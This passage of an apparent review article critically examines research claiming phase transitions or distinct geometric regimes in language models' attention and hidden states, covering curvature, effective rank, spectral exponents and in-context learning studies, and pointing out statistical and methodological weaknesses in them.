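Pender applies the hypothesis to language models by treating the user and the model as a pair in which the user's prompt acts like an inhibitory neuron. Pender first compared the prompt to an SST interneuron, which restrains an otherwise unconstrained model, but the third version of the preprint compares it to a VIP interneuron, which releases a model that is suppressed by default. These roles are opposites, and an analogy that fits both doesn't predict how attention should respond. Pender's other papers cite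 the preprint under more than one identifier, so anyone who quotes it should give the version. The details below come from the third.

The energy argument doesn't apply to GPT-2 either. A brain can save energy by sending fewer signals, but GPT-2 performs the same number of multiplications whether a head spreads its attention over 50 tokens or puts it all on one. Pender's "low-latency" corridors are therefore no faster than any other attention pattern. Training might still favour sparse patterns because they give better answers. Pender does suggest that models' geometry is why they stop improving on logically complex problems, but the preprint's abstract and summary report no accuracy results that would test this.

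### The experiment on GPT-2

Pender compared GPT-2's attention on ordinary prompts and on prompts with logical operators such as "if" and "not". The prompts had the same number of tokens. For each head, Pender built a directed attention graph, left out the first token to remove the attention sink, and turned each weight *p* into a distance, −log *p* + ε. The small constant ε keeps the distance above zero when the weight is 1. Pender then measured the Forman curvature of these graphs.

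With ordinary prompts, the curvature was about 50 to 70. Logical operators lowered it by about 45 in what Pender calls "Heads 4 and 5". Pender interpreted this as a "macroscopic phase transition", in which a dense web of connections collapses into a sparse, hierarchical tree.

This result is hard to judge from the preprint's abstract and summary, which don't report the number of prompts, any statistical test, or how much the curvature varied from prompt to prompt. They also don't specify the layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with its own Head 4 and Head 5, so the label could refer to any of 24 heads. The baseline is unclear too. The summary mentions matched prompts, but the abstract attributes the baseline to "autoregressive sampling", which normally means text that the model generates itself. If GPT-2 generated part of the text, the comparison would mix the effect of the prompt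 with the effect of the generated text. Pender published the scripts for the measurements and the drawings, so others can check these points.

The drawings are not independent evidence for the curvature result, because the drawings and the curvatures come from the same graphs. The drawings use the Kamada-Kawai method, which places tokens so that the distances on the page match the path lengths in the graph as closely as possible. With logical prompts, the centre of the drawing empties out, which Pender regards as physical confirmation of the curvature result.

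### Numbers that don't fit the geometry

The reported figures contradict the description. A curvature that starts between 50 and 70 and falls by 45 ends between 5 and 25, which is still positive, whereas hyperbolic space has negative curvature. The conclusion could be right only if the two heads started well below the quoted range. Pender also calls the starting point Euclidean, but a flat space has zero curvature, as it does in Pender's own brain simulations. The abstract describes the baseline both as dense and as a "disconnected syntax chain", and a graph can't be both.

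The meaning of a drop of 45 is also uncertain. The baseline values are too high for two of the formulas discussed earlier, but the version that counts triangles could produce them. Under that formula, every edge in a complete graph of 60 tokens scores 60. Removing a quarter of the edges at random would lower the average to about 13, a slightly larger drop than Pender's, but the graph would still look nothing like a tree. If Pender used this formula, the "massive structural collapse" could be a modest loss of edges.

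Leaving out the first token can cause such thinning. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and divides the rest evenly among 50 others, so each gets 0.002. If a different prompt raises the first token's share to 95%, each of the others gets 0.001. Even though the first token is left out of the graph, its larger share lengthens every remaining distance by log 2, or 0.69. A fixed threshold between 0.001 and 0.002 would remove all of these edges from the second graph and none from the first. Rescaling each row to sum to one would prevent this, but Pender's summary does not mention rescaling.

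The design compares only prompts with and without logical operators, so it could not reveal a phase transition even with flawless measurements. At best, it supports the regime claim. Testing for a transition would require varying something by degrees, such as the number of operators.

### The follow-up with five kinds of prompt

Pender's second study addresses some of these problems. It acknowledges that the first used a narrow set of prompts and could not tell whether the effect came from logic or from prompt structure in general. The new set has five classes:

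- descriptive prompts, which serve as the baseline
- logical or relational prompts
- prompts that are structured but not logical
- prompts about abstract ideas
- minimal pairs

Pender ran the same analysis on GPT-2 and on Qwen 0.5B, an Alibaba model with about half a billion parameters. The measures were mean Forman curvature, graph density, row entropy and average shortest path.

In both models, logical and relational prompts differed from the other classes on several measures. The difference remained when Pender compared these prompts with the structured prompts and within the minimal pairs. It was concentrated in certain heads. It was strongest in the middle-to-late layers of GPT-2 and clearest in the deeper layers of Qwen.

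This is better evidence than the first study provided, because it rules out the simplest version of the objection that any orderly prompt would have the same effect. But it supports a weaker claim. Pender now writes that formal constraints reorganise the routes along which attention carries information, and no longer claims that logic triggers a fixed hyperbolic mode. Comparing prompt classes is a suitable test of the new claim, which is about regimes.

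However, the abstract gives no effect sizes or direction for the change in curvature, so it is unclear whether the original drop of 45 appeared again, shrank or reversed. The agreement among the four measures is also limited evidence, because all four could reflect the same change. When a head concentrates its attention, its row entropy falls. If the graph has a threshold, the head also loses edges, which lowers the density and changes the curvature and the paths.

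The class of logical or relational prompts is broad, too. "Anna is taller than Ben" states a relation without making an argument, while "if it rains, the match is off" contains a logical operator. If only one of these types affects attention, an average over the class would hide that. *Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) used a wider range of subjects, with 20 matched prompts from seven domains, including logical, emotional, moral and nonsense ones. This range makes it easier to see whether logic is special or is one of many subjects that have an effect. But Manson's curvature describes how sharply the path of the hidden states bends, so those results can neither confirm nor refute Pender's.

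Pender has since revised the brain hypothesis in the same direction, dropping the emphasis on whole-network transitions and basing most of the explanation on a small set of connections with the lowest curvature. If that also applies to transformers, the mean curvature used in the follow-up is a poor summary, because changes in a few important edges would hardly change the average.

### Which heads and which layers

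The effect could plausibly be concentrated in some heads, since heads specialise. But some heads would show larger differences than others even if the prompts had no effect, and with four measures per head, some of these differences would pass a significance test by chance. A simple safeguard is to pick the heads using half of the prompts and measure the effect on the other half.

The difference in depth between the two models is harder to interpret. GPT-2 and Qwen differ in architecture, size, training data and tokeniser, any of which could be responsible. The prompts may also matter. *Transformer xray depth profiles* (2026), a blog post, compared attention in 16 pairs of contexts. In each pair, one context supported an intended continuation and the other contradicted it. The layers with the largest changes differed between the pairs about DNA, *Romeo and Juliet* and the end of the Second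 World War, although all three ran through the same 24-layer model. A different set of logical prompts might therefore shift the peak in GPT-2 or Qwen.

Curvature also changes with depth for reasons unrelated to logic. *The Geometrical and Topological Signature of Transformers* reports that attention in GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium becomes more contractive in later layers, and contraction is associated with positive Ollivier-Ricci curvature. Studies should therefore compare prompt classes within a layer, because an average over all layers could hide an effect that occurs in only a few.

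### What else could explain the difference

Matching prompts by token count removes the effect of length, but prompts matched for GPT-2 must be matched again for Qwen because it uses a different tokeniser. Leaving out the first token removes the sink itself but not its influence on the other weights, as the example above showed.

Word choice is a more serious problem. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, an online analysis, shows that e^score in this layer is the product of two factors, one for the position of the earlier token and one for its identity. Suppose four visible tokens have equal factors, so each receives 25% of the attention. Replacing one with a word whose identity factor is five times as large gives that word 63% and leaves the others with 12.5% each. This happens whatever the sentence means. If the words "if" and "not" have unusual identity factors, logical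 prompts will change the first layer's attention simply because they contain those words.

*The Self-Hating Attention Head*, another online analysis, describes a GPT-2 head that attends from each word to other words of the same kind, for example from "red" to "blue" or from one logical operator to another. If there are none, it attends to the start of the text. The head would therefore respond to a list of colours as well as to a prompt with several logical operators. With the first token left out, it would probably make logical prompts look better connected than descriptive ones, so it cannot explain Pender's original drop. But the head does show that the topic of a prompt can alter an attention graph without any reasoning.

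The same head is also a problem for Pender's new interpretation, in which logic shapes the routes and meaning is the "payload" that travels along them. The distinction has some basis, because a head's attention weights determine where it takes information from and its value vectors determine what that information is. But the weights depend on the words, and in this head they depend on what kind of thing a word refers to, so meaning helps choose the route.

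Repetition is perhaps the strongest rival explanation for the first result. Logical prompts often repeat phrases because a conclusion reuses the terms of its premises, as in "If the lamp is lit, the door is open. The lamp is lit, so the door is open." Descriptive prompts rarely repeat phrases this way. At the second "lamp", an induction head attends to the "is" that followed the first one. This concentrates its attention on a few tokens, which makes its graph sparser. Pender's first study located the drop in "specific induction heads", where one would expect repetition to matter most.

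Punctuation and word frequency could also affect the geometry. Arguments tend to have more commas and full stops than descriptions of the same length, and some of GPT-2's layers attend heavily to punctuation. Formal words such as "implies" are rarer than most words in a simple description, and some heads attend more to rare words.

Comparing logical prompts with structured but non-logical ones rules out these explanations only if the two sets match in repetition, punctuation and word frequency. A numbered list, for instance, is structured but may not repeat any phrases. Minimal pairs are a stricter control because most of the text stays the same. But if a pair differs only in that "if" replaces "when", any difference in attention could come from the word's identity rather than the prompt's logic.

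One can vary a prompt without changing its words by rearranging them. The following four prompts form two pairs. The prompts in each pair share an opening sentence and contain the same words and punctuation.

| Prompt | Argument | Order of the two clauses in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| If the lamp is lit, the door is open. The lamp is lit, so the door is open. | Valid | Same as in the first sentence |
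| If the lamp is lit, the door is open. The door is open, so the lamp is lit. | Invalid | Reversed |
| The door is open if the lamp is lit. The lamp is lit, so the door is open. | Valid | Reversed |
| The door is open if the lamp is lit. The door is open, so the lamp is lit. | Invalid | Same as in the first sentence |

The second pair is necessary because an induction head might respond to the order in which the clauses are repeated. The first prompt's attention patterns should resemble the fourth's if attention depends on that order, and the third's if it depends on whether the conclusion follows. Noël was able to separate valid from invalid proofs, which suggests that attention can reflect validity, at least in a larger model. GPT-2 may be too weak to distinguish the two. In that case, Pender's regime could still be real, but it would more likely be a response to the vocabulary and form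 of logical sentences than to reasoning.

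## Do other kinds of prompt produce distinct internal states?

Paradoxes, reasoning problems, program code and other kinds of prompt produce measurably different internal activity in language models, but nobody has shown that a phase transition separates them. The studies compare categories of prompt without varying anything gradually, so at best they support the claim that distinct regimes exist, and only if the differences do not come from prompt length or vocabulary.

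### Paradoxes and the rank of attention

The sentence "This statement is false" has no consistent truth value, since it is false if it is true and true if it is false. "This sentence has exactly eight words in it" also refers to itself, but counting its words shows that it is true. In *When Self-Reference Fails to Close*, Bae (2026) asked whether language models process the two differently.

Bae wrote 300 prompts at 14 levels, from plain facts and nonsense to paradoxes, and ran them through four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, Bae recorded up to 106 measures of hidden states, attention and output. In the main analysis, Bae grouped paradoxes with similar prompts, such as endless regresses and sentences that refer to each other in a circle, and compared them with three other groups.

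| Paradoxes compared with | Significant differences | Of these, large |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and sentences with false presuppositions | 255 of 381 | 177 |
| Self-reference that can be settled, and questions about the model itself | 281 of 397 | 198 |
| Hard prompts that have a consistent answer | 56 of 397 | 9 |

Each test covers one measure in one model, and a "large" difference is one of more than 0.8 standard deviations between group averages. Self-reference alone does not explain the differences, because self-referential prompts that can be resolved were about as stable as factual text on several measures. But paradoxes were much more similar to other hard prompts, so most of the effect may come from difficulty or unusual content.

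Bae's main measure is effective rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix uses. Compared with plain facts, paradoxes raised it by 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations in three models. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-11B, the rise was 1.3 standard deviations and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

This matrix is the attention output, not the attention pattern. Each of its rows is what the layer's attention adds to one token's hidden state, so a higher effective rank means that these additions point in more varied directions. Bae describes this as globally dispersed attention, but more even attention would tend to lower the rank, as in the rank collapse described earlier. A prompt with more varied words could also raise the rank without changing the attention pattern. For example, if four tokens each attend only to themselves, the output can have a rank of 4 when their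 value vectors are perpendicular, but only 1 when they are identical.

Longer prompts can also have higher ranks. When Bae added sequence length to the analysis, 237 of the 397 results stayed significant, but Bae presents this as a control for the length of the models' responses, not of the prompts. Within the paradox group, the highest ranks came from prompts whose sentences refer to each other. These prompts need at least two sentences, so their higher ranks are consistent with an effect of length, although the differences within the group were not significant after correction.

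### What the corrections can and cannot fix

To correct for multiple testing, Bae divided the significance level for five hypotheses fixed in advance by 13, the number of tests those hypotheses required in the first three models. Four of the 13 tests succeeded, two of them for effective rank. For the group comparisons, Bae controlled the false discovery rate at 5%, so roughly 14 of the 281 differences in the second row of the table should be false positives.

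Neither correction shows how many separate findings there are. Bae measures both effective rank and the entropy used to calculate it, so the two rise and fall together. Bae also records each four times, for early, middle and late layers and for their average. A single change in the attention output could therefore produce eight positive results in each model.

The prompt grouping also came from the data. Bae noticed it in an earlier set of 810 runs per model and retested it after expanding that set to 900, so most of the data in the retest was not new. Gemma-2-9B is a better check because Bae added it after analysing the other three models, although the prompts were the same.

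The strictest comparison changes a single word, as in "This sentence is false" and "That sentence is false". Across 30 such pairs, 42 of 387 tests were significant, and five of those showed large effects. They were mainly in the similarity of word vectors, the scores for the first output token and attention to the self-referential words. Some of these change automatically when "that" replaces "this".

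The models gave contradictory answers to 36% to 63% of the paradoxes, compared with 2.5% to 15% of the ordinary statements. But Bae's program counts an answer as contradictory if it contains both affirmative and negative words, and a correct explanation of the liar paradox usually contains both. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Bae replaced the hidden states of a "this" prompt with those of its "that" partner, one layer at a time. In 4 of 20 cases, this removed the contradiction at one or more of the 36 layers.

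### A revised test with circular statements

Bae has since rebuilt the study as *Phantom Paradoxes*. In the new prompts, several statements refer to one another's truth in a circle. The main comparison uses 56 such systems of statements, each with exactly one solution. Each is paired with a version that replaces the references closing the circle with fixed truth values. The solution stays the same, but a reader can work it out step by step. All four models reported a contradiction more often for the circular systems, by 31 percentage points on average.

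This time, Bae measured the attention weights themselves, taking the last 32 tokens of each prompt in a middle layer and dividing the effective rank by 32. Bae predicted a higher rank for the circular systems, but on average it was lower by 0.0009, or about 0.03 of one direction out of 32. Only Llama-3.2-11B showed the predicted increase. The result does not directly contradict the first version, because these systems have a solution and the liar sentence does not, but it indicates that circular truth is not enough to raise the rank of attention.

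A classifier using 15 measures of hidden states and attention distinguished circular systems from their twins almost perfectly within each model. When Bae trained it on three models, tested it on the fourth and excluded the test data from the scaling, it scored between 0.62 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The internal difference is real, but much of it is specific to each model.

There is other evidence that self-reference has a detectable effect on a model's internal states. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) identified a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 that separates self-referential from descriptive processing. The original papers are worth checking, because *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Bae's first version as evidence of "attention-rank collapse", the opposite of the reported increase.

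### Reasoning compared with recall

Liu (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Thought*, reports "spectral phase transitions" between reasoning and factual recall in 11 models with up to 7 billion parameters. These results concern hidden states, not attention patterns. For each layer, Liu stacks the hidden states of all tokens into a matrix, sorts its singular values from largest to smallest and fits a power law in which the *k*-th value is proportional to

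k^(−α).

If the exponent α is 1, the tenth singular value is a tenth of the largest, and if α is 0.5, it is about a third. A lower α therefore means that the hidden states have substantial components along more directions.

According to Liu's abstract, α was significantly lower for reasoning than for recall in nine of the 11 models, but the results table shows this for only seven. In the table, α was significantly higher for reasoning in two instruction-tuned Qwen models and did not differ significantly in the other two models. The table's columns also seem to be mislabelled. In every model, the gap between the "reasoning" and "factual" columns equals the shift from prompt to response that Liu reports elsewhere, so the columns probably contain values for responses and prompts.

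Liu's second main finding is that instruction tuning reverses the effect, but in Qwen2.5-3B the reversal disappears when only the responses are measured. Over the prompt and response together, α was 0.318 lower for reasoning than for recall before tuning and 0.121 higher after it. In the responses alone, α was higher for reasoning both before tuning (by 0.301) and after it (by 0.291). The only other pair of models, Phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini, is a poor comparison because the two also differ in size and architecture.

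Length might explain part of this pattern. In all the Qwen models, α was lower in the response than in the prompt. If reasoning problems produce longer answers, the response would make up more of the text and lower the overall α, even if α within the answers is no lower than for other prompts. Longer answers would also add singular values to the fit, because texts of this length have one per token. Liu's t-test adjusts for neither effect.

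Liu uses "phase transition" for both the average difference between reasoning and recall, which has no control parameter, and a sudden change in α while the model writes its answer. Liu calculated α over a sliding window of ten tokens in one model and found large changes near words such as "step" and at paragraph breaks. But each token makes up a tenth of the window, so one unusual token can change α sharply when it enters and again when it leaves, without any wider reorganisation. Some changes in a series will always be the largest, and Liu's examples do not show that these fall at step boundaries more often than they would by chance.

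*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses physics terms even more loosely. It calls legal reasoning "crystalline" and scientific and mathematical reasoning "liquid", and describes a phase transition between models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Comparing only two model sizes can't show whether the change is sudden or gradual, and the transition it describes is across model sizes, not prompts.

### Predicting correct answers

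Liu also reports that α perfectly predicts whether Qwen2.5-7B will answer a reasoning problem correctly. Liu gave the model 200 problems, trained a classifier on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every problem had been tested. The AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, reached 1.000 in the later layers.

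This only shows that the classifier works on more problems of the same kinds. The AUC was already 0.937 at layer 0, where the network has done little or no reasoning, so the classifier may have detected which problems are easy for the model. If a model solves nearly all two-step sums and fails nearly all four-step ones, problem length predicts whether its answer is correct.

Liu then tested 40 problems of four new types, such as tracing program code and solving logic puzzles. The AUC fell to 0.600, with an uncertainty of 0.10, and was 0.44 for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The results also pose a problem for Liu's argument that successful reasoning goes with low α. In a late layer, α was slightly higher for correct answers to the new problems, yet Liu describes this as the same direction as before.

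More careful tests still find a strong signal. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) used the path of the hidden states to predict whether a response was correct, in models of three sizes. No question appeared in both the training and the test data. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90 for complete responses and between 0.77 and 0.88 after the first fifth of the response. The models answered each of the 86 questions three times, and for most questions the three answers were all right or all wrong. A predictor could therefore score well here too just by recognising easy questions.

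The closest comparison for attention itself is Noël's study of mathematical proofs. In all seven models, valid proofs produced more even attention and better-connected attention graphs than invalid ones. Because the differences had the same direction in every model, they are better evidence of a general difference than Liu's exponents, whose direction varied between models.

### Paths through the layers

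Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, compared five families of prompts: semantic categories, small changes of wording, analogies, multi-step reasoning and ambiguous words. They tested GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B with 30 prompts from each family. For most prompts, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens at each layer and traced the path of this average through the network. They measured curvature as the angle by which the path turns from one layer to the next.

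The average turn was 41° to 48° for reasoning, 31° to 35° for analogies and only 15° to 18° for small changes of wording. In untrained networks, the prompt families differed by less than 3°, so the effect depends on training. This doesn't prove that curvature reflects task difficulty, because prompts ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and Pandey and colleagues used the last content token instead of an average for single-word concepts. In many trained models, the first token also has a very large hidden state, which affects the average more in short prompts. Untrained networks would not show this artefact, so the comparison with them doesn't rule it out.

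The prompt families also differ in kind, so they don't form a scale from changes of wording through analogies to reasoning. Pandey and colleagues describe a "three-phase" structure, but its phases are stages of depth that every prompt passes through. They also report that the hidden states of an ambiguous word such as "bank" gradually diverge in different contexts, ending about five times as far apart as they started. However, a figure caption describes the numbers for this result as "mock data", so the result needs checking against real measurements.

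### Shifts, rotations and stretches

Prompts can reorganise hidden states in a simple way. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images after different questions. For example, they gave Llama-3-8B each of 1,920 short stories twice, once after a question about its topic and once after a question about the emotion it expressed. This produced two hidden states per story, and they looked for a single rule that would turn all the topic states into the emotion states.

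Cheng and Kriegeskorte tried increasingly flexible rules for describing how the states change. The simplest shifts every state by the same amount. The next can also rotate, reflect and evenly resize the whole set of states, which preserves its shape. Further rules allow stretching in particular directions, then any linear mixture of directions, and finally a nonlinear change. The researchers fitted each rule to some of the stories or images and tested it on others. Across three language models, three models that also process images, and six datasets, the shape-preserving rules captured much of the change.

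These rules did not fully reproduce the effect of the new question. A rotation leaves the relative distances between stories unchanged, so it cannot bring two sad stories closer together if one is about work and the other about family. A linear mixture can do this by stretching the directions that represent emotion and compressing those that represent topic. When the researchers altered the hidden state at one layer and let the model continue, the linear mixture was the first rule to nearly recover the arrangement of stories produced by the new question. The model's answers also moved closer to those it gave to that question.

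The study is evidence against the idea that a new prompt always scrambles a model's internal geometry. But a change that follows a simple rule isn't necessarily gradual. When water boils at ordinary pressure, the average distance between its molecules grows about twelvefold, which is close to an even enlargement, yet boiling is an abrupt, first-order transition. The experiment compares only two endpoints, so it doesn't show what happens for prompts in between. The more direct evidence of continuity is across layers, where the effect of changing the question was tiny at first and grew almost steadily towards the top.

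### Shared heads and heads that switch

Some attention heads do the same job whether the prompt specifies a task with an instruction ("Give the capital of each country") or with examples ("France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo"). *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified heads whose output, translated into the model's vocabulary, describes the task. These heads were active for both kinds of prompt and helped other heads retrieve the answer. Across 17 tasks, they accounted for between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

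The prompts differed in how strongly they activated these heads, and this explained some of the differences in performance. The paper also traces some failures to competing task representations that dilute the signal of the right one. Judged by output alone, a successful prompt and a failed one can therefore look like separate regimes, even though the model uses the same mechanism to different degrees.

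*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes the clearest case among these findings of content changing what an attention head does. A head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B is dormant on Wikipedia text, where it acts as an attention sink, and active on GitHub code.

Ordinary softmax is enough to explain such a switch. Suppose the first token scores 8 higher than each of 100 other tokens. It then receives 97% of the attention, and the head is dormant. If the prompt gains a token that the head responds to, and that token scores 2 higher than the first, the new token receives 88% of the attention and the first token's share falls to 12%. If the new token's score could rise gradually, attention would shift to it along the usual S-shaped curve. The GPT-2 head that attends to words of the same kind behaves similarly.

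In Schallon's later work on BLOOM, the collapsed heads stayed largely the same from prompt to prompt, which suggests that some sink heads cannot switch. Researchers should therefore identify the switching heads individually before averaging over a layer.

A head that switches completely between code and prose may still show no phase transition in a prompt that mixes them, because it can be active in the rows for code and dormant in the rows for prose. Suppose the first token receives 90% of the attention in prose rows and 10% in code rows. If a share x of the prompt is code, the first token's average attention over all rows is 0.9 − 0.8x, which falls linearly as x increases. A sharp change at a particular share of code would require the rows to influence one another, for example if enough code made the head active in the prose rows too. Researchers could test for this by increasing the share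 of code in small steps, measuring the prose rows separately, and repeating the series at several prompt lengths.

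## Do models reorganise suddenly as a prompt supplies more evidence?

A model's answers and hidden states can change quickly as a prompt supplies more evidence, but nobody has shown a phase transition in its attention patterns. Most results fit a simpler account, in which evidence adds up steadily and the change looks sudden only on a plot of probabilities. The experiments behind these results vary a control parameter, such as the number of examples or the length of the context, which comparisons between types of prompt do not.

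### Why steady updating looks like a jump

Suppose a prompt lists examples of an unusual rule. Before the first example, the model assigns odds of one in a million that the rule applies, and each example multiplies these odds by ten. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

| Examples | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
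| 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.99 |

The first four examples raise the probability only to 1%, and the next three raise it to 91%. Yet every example multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the log odds rise in a straight line. The probability takes 1.9 examples to climb from 10% to 90%, whatever the starting odds. If the starting odds were one in a trillion, the midpoint would move from 6 examples to 12, but the climb would still take 1.9. It would shrink only as a fraction of the examples needed, which is the misleading kind of narrowing described earlier.

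Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of this account to real models. Activation steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to push its answers in some direction. Their formula is

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, b is the starting log-odds, and a, γ and α are constants. Steering thus acts like a change in the starting odds. The exponent makes later examples count for less. If α is 0.5, for instance, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence. With starting odds of one in a million and a first example that still multiplies them by ten, the midpoint then comes after 36 examples, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 23 examples instead of two.

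In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked whether it would make a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. The probability of an answer that matched the persona followed an S-shaped curve, and steering shifted this curve sideways. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer more likely than the alternative, with a correlation of 0.97.

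Bigelow and colleagues' result is a crossover between two regimes by the strict definition, because the formula is smooth across the line where the log-odds are zero. They describe that line as a boundary between distinct phases. The fit doesn't prove that updating is steady within a single prompt, because it uses averages over many prompts, which can hide jumps.

### Grading a conflict

Researchers can also vary the strength of a single cue. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The right answer is always to drive, because the car has to be there, but a short distance suggests walking. They tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, each about double the last, and measured the log-odds of "walk" against "drive". As a control, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop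 is near.

In all seven open models, the car-wash curve had the same S-shape as the control curve. The need for the car only lowered the curve, by a roughly constant amount that ranged from 2 to 10 units of log-odds across models. Six models recommended walking for short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always recommended driving, but only because its preference for walking was weak even in the control. Two similar scenarios, about a petrol station and a tyre shop, showed the same pattern.

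The need for the car shifted the curve without changing its shape, as steering did in the persona experiment. If the models had treated that need as decisive, the curve would have been flat. Unlike in the simple belief example, the log-odds themselves follow an S-shape, so doubling the distance adds the most evidence in the middle of the range and little at the ends. The recommendation flips at a definite distance, but the score behind it passes through zero along the same kind of curve that the models produce for coffee.

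### Repeating one statement

Unlike adding examples, repeating a statement provides no new information. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how repetition affects a model. Their prompts contain a question, a statement asserting a particular answer, repeated up to 1,000 times, and a cue for the answer. They proved that the hidden state at the end of such a prompt approaches a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. The proof assumes an unlimited context and rotary position encoding, a common method that makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

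A simplified attention head shows why repeating the statement has a limited effect. Suppose the question contributes 9 to the softmax total and each copy of the statement contributes 1. Then N copies receive N/(N + 9) of the attention, which is 10% for one copy, 53% for ten, 92% for a hundred and 99% for a thousand. As N grows, the head's output approaches the average of the value vectors in a copy, and further copies hardly change it.

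Hu and colleagues tracked the asserted answer's score minus the score of the model's original answer as the statement was repeated. The limit of this gap depends on the question. If it is negative, the original answer stays ahead however often the statement appears. If each copy instead multiplied the odds by ten, every answer would eventually flip. In their examples, some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many copies and some never. This is consistent with the persona results, because each example there was new.

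The experiments covered six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. By 1,000 copies, the effect on the gap had settled in 87% to 100% of the layers, allowing 10% remaining variation. With a tolerance of 1%, the range was 34% to 95%, so some models were still drifting. The sign of the estimated limit matched the observed change of preference in 80% to 86% of cases on average. However, the estimate uses hidden states from the same long prompt, so it is not a forecast made in advance.

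Whether the answer flips is also an all-or-nothing measure, so it can change suddenly even when the difference between the two answers' scores passes smoothly through zero. The theorem describes very long prompts and doesn't establish how steep the change is as prompts approach that length.

### Familiar words on a hidden grid

The most striking evidence for reorganisation comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed 16 familiar words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words visited by a random walk between neighbours on the grid, without showing the grid itself. In other versions, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours from a ring of ten words, or followed a random walk on a hexagonal lattice of 30. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, and four others from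 the Llama and Gemma families gave similar results.

Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states at a given layer over the latest 50 tokens, then plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" lay close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest. In layer 26 they lay almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring.

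To measure the change, they used the *Dirichlet energy*,

E = Σ G(i,j)·‖h(i) − h(j)‖²,

where h(i) is the average hidden state of word *i*, and G(i,j) is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the hidden graph and 0 otherwise. Suppose three words form a chain and their hidden states are single numbers. If these are 0, 1 and 2 in the order of the chain, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2, counting each link once. If they are 0, 2 and 1, it is 4 + 1 = 5. Low energy therefore means that neighbours have similar hidden states. It would also be low if all the states were the same, but the plots rule this out, and the results were similar, though noisier, when the states were rescaled to a fixed spread.

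The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb rapidly. Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

Words can keep their usual meanings even when a prompt gives them new ones. When the prompt arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, the model's predictions followed the ordinary week only briefly, and came to follow the new order as examples accumulated.

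### The turning point

Park and colleagues found that accuracy rose slowly with the logarithm of context length at first, then more steeply. They fitted two straight lines and took their intersection as the turning point. The turning point came later in larger grids, following a power law in grid size. They found the bend "reminiscent of a second-order phase transition" and suggested *percolation* as an explanation. In percolation, links appear at random between the nodes of a graph until, at a critical density, most of the separate pieces join into one. They call the analogy loose and note that a proper test would need graphs that differ in size at least a hundredfold.

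The evidence for a transition is weak. Two straight lines fitted to a smooth curve still meet in a corner, and an S-shaped curve also begins slowly and then steepens. The power law describes where the bend is, not whether it gets sharper in larger graphs. It can also arise without a transition. If a model needs to see each word about five times, the context it needs grows as a power law, from about 80 words for a four-by-four grid to 500 for a ten-by-ten one.

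Percolation also fits the task poorly. A random walk is a single path, so the links it has used are always connected, and there are never separate pieces to join. In the ring experiment the pairs are scattered, but a ring splits in two as soon as two links are missing, so it would become connected only when the prompt had shown nearly every link. Percolation could still describe the links the model has picked up, if these are a random subset of those in the prompt, but the experiments do not measure that subset.

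### Copying instead of reorganising

Park and colleagues considered and rejected the idea that the model merely copies. They assumed that a copying model gives a valid next word whenever the current word has appeared before. After *l* words from a graph with *n* words, the probability that the current word has already appeared is about 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l, which for a 16-word graph is 0.998 after 100 words. Llama-3.1-8B improves much more slowly, and in a reproduction of the grid experiment, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reports an accuracy of about 0.90 only after some 1,000 words. But a copying model need not be perfect after seeing a word once, so a slow rise doesn't rule out copying.

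The reproduction provides strong evidence that the model solves the task by copying. As Olsson and colleagues describe it, an induction head relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the token after it. On a random walk, every word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word is one of its neighbours, so copying any of them gives a valid step.

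To test this, the study set the outputs of selected heads to zero.

| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
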